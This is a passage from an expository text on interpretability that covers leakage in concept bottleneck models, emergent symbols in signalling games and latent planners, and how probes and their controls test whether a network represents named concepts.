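total error = answer error + λ × concept error

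A larger λ gives the concept labels more influence on training. If λ is zero, they have none and the result is an ordinary network.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3. The ordinary network predicts no concepts, so its figure in the last column comes from a probe, a small classifier that Koh and colleagues trained to predict the concepts from the network's activations.

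The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by more than six percentage points with independent or sequential training, but by only 2.4 with joint training. Koh and colleagues note that joint training lets the model change its concepts to improve its answers, which also makes leakage possible.

The bottleneck also made the bird model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against one kind during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Several species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

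### Correcting a concept at run time

A radiologist using the knee model might see that it has reported a bone spur where there is only a flaw in the image. She can change the value to "absent", and the second part of the model will calculate a new grade. This kind of correction is called an intervention, and it also tests whether the model uses the concept. If the grade never changes after such corrections, the model is not using the bone-spur variable to calculate it.

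Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but it took several to make a large difference. The researchers corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. The results are still optimistic, because the simulation assumes that the person correcting the concepts never makes a mistake.

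Corrections are harder to make when the second part takes raw scores as input, because a raw score can be any number. For the jointly and sequentially trained bird models, the researchers used the 95th percentile of a concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Converting the scores to probabilities made corrections to the joint model more effective, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

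Independent training gave the best results after every concept had been corrected, because the second part had learned from true values. By contrast, a joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01 became slightly less accurate when the researchers gave it the true concepts. Its concept scores had stopped matching their labels, so the second part had not learned to use the true values correctly.

Correcting a concept's value shows how the model works, which may differ from how the disease works. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, correcting the "swelling" variable may make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

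### How a correct concept can leak

Suppose a model has to identify four equally common species of bird, and its only concept is "black wings". Two of the species have black wings and two do not. The model might learn these scores:

| Species | Black wings | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.75 |
| C | no | 0.25 |
| D | no | 0.05 |

Someone who knows only whether a bird has black wings can narrow it down to two of the four species, so they can guess correctly at most half the time. But the model's second part can use the concept scores to tell all four species apart. An overseer who rounds each score to "yes" or "no" will find the correct answer for every bird.

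When the overseer sets bird B's black-wings score to 0.95 to confirm that it has black wings, the model's answer changes to "A", even though the correction is true.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the bird model reaches 90 per cent accuracy, Λ is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Kalampalikis and colleagues found a similar case in FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", which cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier given the true concepts was 60 per cent accurate, while a concept bottleneck model reached 91 per cent, a surplus of 0.31. When the researchers corrected the bottleneck model's concepts, its accuracy fell to about that of the classifier.

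This measure is easy to understand but misses some leakage. If the true concepts are enough to identify every class, the best possible accuracy is 100 per cent, so Λ is zero whatever the scores contain. A model that makes many concept errors could also leak without exceeding the limit.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts how researchers described the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, and found that a network could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that soft scores, which can take any value in a range, let the second part use information about other concepts or the answer.

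Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the four-species example, but it may not be enough when there are many concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with these hard values, although it was weaker. This could happen if, for example, the network regularly marks species B as having a long beak when it doesn't. The second part can then learn to use that mistake to recognise B. Independent training prevents this, because the second part never sees the network's mistakes while it is learning.

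### Measuring leakage with information theory

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; *y*)/H(*y*) − I(*c*; *y*)/H(*y*))

Here *c* is the true concept, ĉ is the model's score and *y* is the correct answer. H(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the measure Armstrong suggested for grounding. With four equally likely species, H(*y*) is two bits. Knowing whether the wings are black removes one bit, while the scores in the table remove both, so CTL is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

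Their second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. If wing colour and beak length are unrelated in the data but their scores help predict each other, the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

Parisini and colleagues showed the need for such measures with two models trained on images of coloured three-dimensional shapes. Both models, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with a λ of 0.01, scored 100 per cent on the concepts and on the answers. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with a λ of 0.1 did as well as a second part trained directly on the true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. Both leakage scores revealed the difference, although the models' ordinary accuracy was identical.

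Across eight datasets, the correlation with the damage done by correcting every concept ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.41 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. An earlier measure did worse, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores were least informative on photographs of skin lesions, so an engineer working with medical images should still test corrections directly.

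Makonnen and colleagues ask how much the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | ĉ, *c*)

In the bird example, one bit of uncertainty remains after learning the true concept and none remains after also seeing the score, so the leakage is one bit. To estimate these quantities, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores together. On artificial data, their estimates generally fell as they reduced the leakage. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

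### Training choices that increase leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to identify four causes of leakage. One is a low λ, which penalises the model only slightly for distorting its concepts to improve its answers. Raising λ reduced leakage, but leakage levelled off above zero, and when λ exceeded about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly.

Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers rather than a single score. This makes them more accurate when concepts are missing, but the lists can also hold a lot of extra information. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, stronger concept supervision made each list more informative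 about the other concepts as well as its own.

Missing concepts also increased leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour under the microscope, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the biopsy contains clues about the spread, the model may learn to encode them in a score such as "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

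A second part that is too simple can also cause leakage. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present. A layer that only adds up weighted scores cannot express this rule, so training may change the scores so that they contain the answer. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons where the second part was too simple for the task. This is a drawback of the common advice to keep the second part simple so that people can read it.

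Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts alone, starting with a simple one, before training the full model. If only the flexible classifiers do well, the second part of the model needs more flexibility. If none does well, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. If the engineer cannot get more labels, they advise concluding that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

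### The dispute over removing leakage

Most real lists of concepts are incomplete, so following this advice strictly would rule out many uses. By 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to remove leakage or control it.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue for removing leakage. They point out that standard training requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. They add a penalty that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else is in the image. They call the resulting model a minimal concept bottleneck model. In the four-species example, the penalty would push A and B towards the same score.

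To test for leakage, they withheld some known properties from the list of concepts and measured how much the model's scores still revealed about them. In one set of artificial images, where the task was to name a shape, they withheld the colours of the floor and walls. In CUB, they withheld more than half of the bird attribute groups. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about the withheld properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained.

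| Model | Shapes: withheld information | Shapes: accuracy | Birds: withheld information | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The weak penalty removed most of the withheld colour information from the shape model without affecting its accuracy, so a small leak can still make a large difference to the answers. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the later drop in accuracy to about 30 per cent as a defect, because it shows that the model had stopped using information outside its concepts. On the birds, even the strong penalty left well over half of the withheld information in the model.

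They also found that correcting many concepts could make a standard bottleneck model less accurate. Their minimal models with weak or medium penalties generally benefited most from corrections. On animal photographs, where all the models leaked very little, the differences nearly disappeared.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nobody will use a model whose accuracy collapses in this way, and that some leakage can be benign. He proposes that leakage is benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong answers given after all the concepts are replaced with their true values. The model's second part then has to learn to use corrected concepts, but it can still draw on the extra information.

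He tested the penalty on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional units with no assigned meaning, which could leak a lot of information. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck, and it predicted the concepts almost as well. Corrections also improved its answers, whereas a similar model trained without the penalty had gained little or nothing from them.

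Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used to recognise each species. The leaky and independent models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the independent one. However, the comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights. The leaky model was about 26 percentage points more accurate, and most of that gain presumably came from the 500 units that nobody can interpret.

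He replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can only partly explain its answers. This is true of why a species has its name, but if a model has no leakage, an overseer can still recalculate its answer from the displayed concepts. With the leaky model, the overseer would also need to understand the other 500 numbers.

Later in 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found a problem with his two conditions. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), they proved that even if a model satisfies one condition exactly and the other as closely as one likes, a true correction can still do arbitrarily large harm. The conditions describe what information the model contains but do not control how its second part responds when someone changes only some of that information.

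Suppose a knee model often misses bone spurs in blurred x-rays, and its unlabelled units compensate by raising the grade whenever an image is blurred. If a radiologist marks a spur the model missed, the model raises the grade for both the spur and the blur, so the grade comes out too high.

Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but in practice people correct a few. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model was at some point worse than it had been before any corrections.

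They then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. This cut the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4 per cent, a figure that includes even tiny increases in error, and reduced the average size of the worst harm by 92.6 per cent. Accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what the task required.

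These experiments give good reason to use leaky models when the concepts are mainly meant to let experts improve the answers, provided the engineer tests partial corrections. They give less reason to use such models when an overseer wants to know why a model gave its answer.

### Concepts chosen by language models

People often leave concepts out because labels are expensive. A radiologist has to examine every x-ray, and someone has to decide in advance which signs to record. Parisini and colleagues describe an increasingly popular alternative, which is to use a language model to generate concepts for a task. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well each image matches each concept, and the engineer trains only the second part. Engineers can also take concepts from the network itself, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people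 then try to name.

Automatic concepts save labour but make errors harder to find, since there may be no human labels to compare them with. Parisini and colleagues expect models trained on these concepts to leak like other sequentially trained models, because CLIP's scores may contain information about the answer as well as the named concept. They suggest testing the method on datasets that already have human labels. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests their concept lists are incomplete too. The method also requires concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the field.

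Almudévar and colleagues tested for leakage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They took 143 attributes that other researchers had obtained from the language model GPT-3, trained models on 64 of them and withheld the rest. A standard bottleneck's scores removed 18.5 per cent of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes. The strongest penalty reduced this only to 17.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 73.8 to 70.5 per cent.

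Developers can also build a concept layer into a language model. If the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a short list of concepts such as "praises the acting" and "complains about the length" might cover most of what matters. Generating text is much harder because the model must predict the next token. After "The Louvre is located in", concepts such as "geography" and "France" fit "Lyon" as well as "Paris". No manageable list could determine every next word, so a strict bottleneck would probably make the model much less accurate. A developer who wants fluent text would have to let the scores leak or add a side channel that carries information without passing through the concepts.

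A model with a side channel could match an ordinary language model while making almost no use of its concept layer, so good accuracy is little evidence of how much the concepts contribute. Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch off the side channel while training image classifiers, which pushes the model to use its concepts where it can. They then measure what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts.

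On the clothing pictures, their model without a side channel was about 57 per cent accurate and showed no surplus accuracy. Adding the channel raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent, almost the same as an ordinary network's. The channel's output hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the eight concepts were enough to identify, but it varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, where the concepts were not enough. An overseer could run the same check on a language model by switching off its side channel and seeing which words change.

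## Letting a system form its own symbols and naming them afterwards

A list of concepts chosen in advance can leave out something the task needs, and a model may then encode the missing information under another concept's name. An engineer can instead let the system form its own discrete symbols as a task requires them. People then name each symbol by guessing what it stands for, and those guesses need to be tested.

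### The Talking Heads

In 1999, the AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues pointed pairs of steerable cameras at white boards with coloured shapes. Software agents travelled over the internet between boards in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities, and took turns using the cameras. *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes how the agents started with no words or categories and built up a shared vocabulary.

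Each agent divided its camera's picture into objects and measured every object on several channels, including colour, brightness, size and position. Two agents then played a guessing game. The speaker chose one object as the topic and looked for a category that fitted this object and nothing else on the board. Each category was a range on a channel, such as the left half of horizontal position. If no existing category singled out the topic, the speaker made a new one, for example by splitting the left half in two. It then used the word it associated most strongly with the category, or made up a random word if it had none.

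The hearer looked up the word, found an object that matched its own meaning for the word, and turned its camera to point at the object. If that object was the topic, both agents raised the score of the link they had used between the word and its meaning, and lowered the scores of competing links. Otherwise, they lowered the score of the link they had used, and the speaker pointed to the topic. The hearer could then guess the speaker's meaning and store it.

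Successful words spread because agents preferred words with high scores. Over four months, a population that grew to almost 2,000 agents played 400,000 games. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but settled on a core of about 100 words for concepts such as "left", "green" and "large". Words for slight differences in lighting failed to spread, because the light looked different from another angle.

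### Whether this solved the problem

Steels (2008) based the claim in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* on a decade of such experiments, including later ones with walking robots. He accepts that the robot Shakey could already follow commands about the objects around it in the early 1970s, but its programmers had decided what "pyramid" meant and written the procedure for recognising one. He considers training on labelled examples insufficient too, because people still choose the examples and supply the words. His agents made their own categories and words, and he takes their nearly total success in the games as the objective test that they had grounded those words.

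In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) objects that the programmers defined success and arranged the system so that it would succeed. He adds that a model of communication need not understand anything, just as a model of lactation does not produce milk. Steels and colleagues openly acknowledge that they programmed the agents to cooperate, gave them all the same visual apparatus, and let them recognise one another's words perfectly. Members of the public could also teach words to agents through a website.

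The channels limited what the agents' words could mean. An agent could form a category for "left" because it measured horizontal position, but not for a texture that no channel recorded.

This falls short of Taddeo and Floridi's demand that nobody supply meaning from outside, but people also inherit their senses and many of their goals. Müller argues that without goals there is no right or wrong use of a symbol, so a ban on supplying goals would rule out any solution. He separates the "hard" problem of how physical processes give rise to meaning, which he thinks involves conscious experience, from the "easy" problem of reproducing the role meaning plays in behaviour. He lists Steels's work among the answers to the easy problem. An overseer can make progress on the easy problem without settling the hard one.

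Even for the easy problem, success in the game does not show what a word means. Steels and Kaplan (1999), in *Situated Grounded Word Semantics*, followed a population of 20 agents that came to use the word "va" for one object. After 3,000 games, the word still had three meanings. For some agents it meant a low value of red, for others a certain value of blue, and for others a certain height on the board. All three meanings picked out the same object, so the agents scored as if they understood one another perfectly.

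The experimenters then moved the object close to another one, so that its position no longer distinguished it. Agents that used "va" for a position began to choose wrongly, and success dropped until they learned a different meaning. The two colour meanings remained in use because no situation had yet distinguished between them.

Steels and Kaplan could list the meanings of "va" because each was a range on a channel they had named themselves. Neural networks usually don't come with such a list.

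### Signalling games between neural networks

In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, two players have to agree on a code. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes a common version for neural networks. A sender sees an input and produces a message. A receiver sees several candidates, one of which is the sender's input, and uses the message to choose among them. Training rewards both networks when the receiver chooses correctly, so the messages become useful even though nobody has assigned them meanings.

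Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, investigated what the messages stand for when the inputs are photographs. They repeated two games from Lazaridou and colleagues (2017). In the first, both networks saw the same two photographs, from different categories, and the sender chose one of 100 words to indicate the target. In the second, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two categories. For example, a sender shown a photograph of one beaver had to direct the receiver to a photograph of another, which should have encouraged the networks to develop words for categories.

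The networks received each photograph as 4,096 numbers, produced by an image network that had already learned to recognise human categories. In one test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these numbers with random ones. The table shows how often the receiver chose correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Training game | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random numbers |
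|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The code therefore worked almost as well when the inputs were random numbers that depicted no beaver or any other object. This result alone doesn't prove that the networks ignored categories, because a beaver detector would also give random numbers some score, and two networks with similar detectors could agree on which input scored higher.

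Stronger evidence came from measuring which photographs each network treated as similar. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs in the sender, the receiver and the original input, and correlated the three sets of results. After successful training on the first game, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input's. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while photographs of a cabin and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

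In the second game, only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The correlation between the networks was 0.90, and their correlations with the input were about 0.4. But the score of 83 per cent on different photographs is well above chance, so those networks must have used something that photographs of the same category tend to share, even if people have no name for it.

People had again supplied part of the system's perception. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such experiments usually rely on a fixed, pretrained image network, so they show how the code relates to that network's output, not how agents might learn to see. The agents in Bouchacourt and Baroni's games drifted away from human categories even though those categories were available in the input.

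### When a code has reusable parts

A code is easier to read if it is compositional, meaning that each part keeps its own meaning in new combinations. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied when such codes emerge. Its 64 objects combined four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted. An answerer saw one object, and a questioner asked two one-word questions, then had to report two of the object's properties, such as colour and shape. The researchers trained the pair on 80 per cent of the objects and tested it on the rest.

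| Questioner's words | Answerer's words | Answerer has memory | Both properties correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

In all three settings, the agents answered perfectly on the training objects. With 64 words each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified each object by its own code. A red filled triangle had at least two codes, "14, 31" and "40, 1". New objects had no agreed code, so the scheme failed on them.

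The agents had twelve answer words, enough to give each colour, shape and style its own word. The answerer instead combined its two replies into a single code for a pair of properties, so a word used in the second round had no meaning independent of the first.

The third setting gave the answerer only four words and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first question from the second, so its reply to a given question had to mean the same thing in either round. The questioner used "X" to ask about colour and "Y" to ask about shape. The answer "1" meant blue after "X" and triangle after "Y". A person could write out this code as a short dictionary and use it to predict conversations about objects the agents had never seen.

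The test set contained only about 13 objects. The last setting changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so their effects cannot be separated. Still, the figures show that codes can all achieve a perfect score in training and differ greatly in how readable they are.

More recent experiments have begun to measure understanding separately from success. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents act in separate environments and share only a signal and a reward, and the experimenters measure how similarly the agents interpret the signals. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) proposes automating the search for rules behind agents' messages, and says that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret them.

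Other researchers have replaced the untrained networks with language models. *GlossoGen* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models in repeated games develop structured codes, and that passing a code on favours versions that are easy to learn. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), the effect of having more possible signals depended on the agents' memory. Agents with a private notebook benefited from more signals, while agents that saw only a window of recent rounds did best with a moderate number.

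These codes should be easier to name, because the models describe objects by familiar features and only have to attach new signals to those features. For the same reason, the codes are weaker evidence that a system can form its own concepts. *From Signals to Structure* acknowledges that the invented language maps arbitrary signals onto meanings that already have a structure.

### Planning with symbols nobody has named

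A system can also form symbols for its own use, without a partner. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, but somebody normally has to describe the states and actions in symbols first. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) proposed Latplan, which learns the symbols from images. It trains on unlabelled pairs of images, each pair showing a puzzle before and after one move.

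A network called a state autoencoder compresses each picture into a list of bits and learns to rebuild the picture from them. Each bit acts as a true-or-false statement, although nobody has assigned it a meaning. Another part of the system learns which changes to the bits correspond to legal moves. Given pictures of a starting position and a goal, a planner searches through lists of bits, and the network turns each step of the plan back into a picture. Asai and Fukunaga tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, and LightsOut, in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours.

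A person can follow such a plan by looking at the pictures, without naming any bits. But the pictures show whole states, so they don't show which bit stands for which fact.

The bits can also be unstable. If the network has more bits than the puzzle needs, a spare bit may make no difference to the rebuilt picture. Nothing forces that bit to stay on or off, so slight noise could flip it. The planner would then treat two pictures of the same position as different states, and might fail to detect that it had reached the goal.

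A later and fuller paper with the same main title, *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), addresses this with a prior, an expectation built into training about how often each bit should be on. Autoencoders of this type usually add a penalty for departing from the prior:

penalty = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the expected probability that a bit is on, and *q* is the probability the network gives it for a particular picture. If *p* is 0.5, the penalty is zero when *q* is also 0.5, so a bit that carries no information about the picture gets the lowest penalty when it is equally likely to be on or off. The 2021 paper sets *p* to 0.1. The penalty at a *q* of 0.5 is then about 0.51, and it falls to zero only when *q* is 0.1, which rounds to "off". According to the paper, this makes the symbols more stable and helps the planner's search. Its tests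 included noise, but only in settings where the pictures showed everything relevant and every action had a predictable result.

The prior treats all the bits alike, so a bit can take on a different meaning each time the system is trained. Swapping two bits throughout the network changes neither the rebuilt pictures nor the penalty. If each of nine bits recorded a different light on a nine-light board, there would be 362,880 ways to match bits to lights. Another training run could also divide the facts among the bits differently. An engineer who has named the bits therefore has to check the names again after retraining.

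### Testing a proposed name

To test a name, an examiner gives the system new inputs and checks whether the name predicts when the symbol will appear. The result depends on which inputs the examiner chooses. In the Talking Heads experiment, the word "bozopite" for a long time meant "large" to some agents and "wide" to others, because large shapes are usually wide. Ordinary examples cannot show which name is right for a given agent, as with Armstrong's black cats and white dogs. The examiner can find out by using a tall, thin shape with a large area.

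The examiner should therefore list rival names first and look for inputs that one name fits and another does not. Moving the object called "va" was a test of this kind, and a change of colour could have distinguished between the two remaining meanings. The examiner should test each agent separately, because agents can use a word successfully while meaning different things by it.

A symbol may also depend on what else is present. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that when they swapped the target and the other input in pairs of random inputs, the sender's preferred word changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. They concluded that the sender was comparing the two inputs rather than naming a fixed property of the target. A code with enough fixed names could produce a similar result, so a clearer test would keep the target and replace the other input. If the word changed, a description of the target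 alone could not be the word's correct name.

Finally, the examiner can intervene on the symbol, as the radiologist did with the knee model. In a signalling game, the examiner can send the receiver a chosen word and check whether it picks the object that the proposed name describes. In Latplan, the examiner can flip the bit named "centre light on" and rebuild the picture. If a corner light also changes, the name is at best incomplete.

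## Testing whether a trained model ties words to what it perceives

Latplan's bits are easy to test because each one is a separate yes-or-no value. Most trained networks lack such values, so an engineer who wants to know whether any of a layer's numbers stand for "pedestrian" has to start from the word and look for a pattern in the numbers that corresponds to it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier like those Koh and colleagues trained to find bird concepts in an ordinary network's activations.

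### Training a probe and its control

To probe a driving network for pedestrians, an engineer runs it on several thousand labelled street images and saves one layer's activation for each. The engineer then trains the probe, a separate classifier, on most of the saved activations and tests it on the rest, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe, the simplest kind, classifies an activation as "pedestrian" if a weighted sum of its numbers is high enough.

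If the probe is right on 95 per cent of the test images, the activations contain enough information to work out whether a pedestrian is present. But the pixels also contain enough information, and a photograph doesn't have a symbol for pedestrians. A powerful probe might be recognising the pedestrians itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The probe received ELMo's activation for a word in a sentence and chose one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags were random, ELMo's training could not have taught it to represent them, and the probe had to memorise the tag for each word. A probe's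 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both sets of tags.

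Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but criticised this one. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that predicting random tags is a rather trivial task, best solved by pure memorisation, whereas natural language is not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since activations that identify each word also make its random tag easier to find. The paper's own probe scored 74.5 per cent on the random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how briefly one can encode the labels given the activations, which reflects the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy.

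The best control for a probe depends on what else the probe could use to score well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls. An engineer probing for pedestrians could similarly shuffle labels among images of the same street to check whether the probe has only learned which streets are busy.

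### What the input already gives away

A probe can pass a control task and still report something obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the score a classifier reaches from simple features of the input without using the network at all. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input. The probe's result is then

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

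Garg applied this to published claims about language models, usually setting the ceiling to a perfect score. One claim was that Llama-2 represents where places are. A probe can predict a town's coordinates from the model's activation for its name, but the spelling of a name is also evidence of location, since a town whose name ends in "-ovsk" is probably in or near Russia. A classifier given only fragments of the names explained 61 per cent of the variation in coordinates across the world. For world and US places, the published probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling, so the model represented more than the spelling. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes scored between 0.22 and 0.36, so they may have detected little more than borough names and numbers.

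The same check weakened a claim that a chat model represents its user's age, gender, education and social status. Probes identified these attributes with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, but a classifier that only counted words and phrases reached 92 to 98 per cent, because the conversations came from role-plays written to reveal the attributes. The model may still represent them, but tests on these conversations cannot show whether it does.

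The evidence for a claim about truth was stronger. Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers were 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements did no better than chance on the translations.

A probe can score well above its floor even if the network doesn't use the information. The second hypothetical car, whose accurate warning light had no connection to the brakes, would have passed every test so far. The engineer therefore has to intervene by shifting the activation for an image of an empty road until the probe reports a pedestrian, then checking whether the car brakes. The engineer also tries a random shift of the same size as a control, because any large disturbance might make a network behave oddly. If only the first shift makes the car brake, the network uses the pattern roughly as its name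 suggests, at least on images like those in the test.

### Colour and direction in text-only models

Some early probing experiments tested whether models trained only on text had learned anything about how the visible world is arranged. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested colour words. They placed 330 colour chips, which 51 people had named, in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They collected activations for the colour words from three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, using sentences such as "the skirt is red".

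In one test, the researchers checked whether the 18 most common colour words had more similar activations when their colours looked more alike to people. They did to a modest extent, with a rank correlation of up to 0.24 for BERT in these sentences, and the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In the other test, a linear probe predicted a chip's position in the colour space from the activations of its names. The probe explained up to 76 per cent of the variation for BERT and 78 per cent for ELECTRA, after the researchers subtracted its score on a control task with shuffled colours.

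Simple counts of which words appear near each colour word, with no neural network, reached 70 to 72 per cent on the same measure. Most of the result therefore reflects how people write about colour, and the language models add little. The researchers also supplied the link between words and colours by training the probe on matching pairs.

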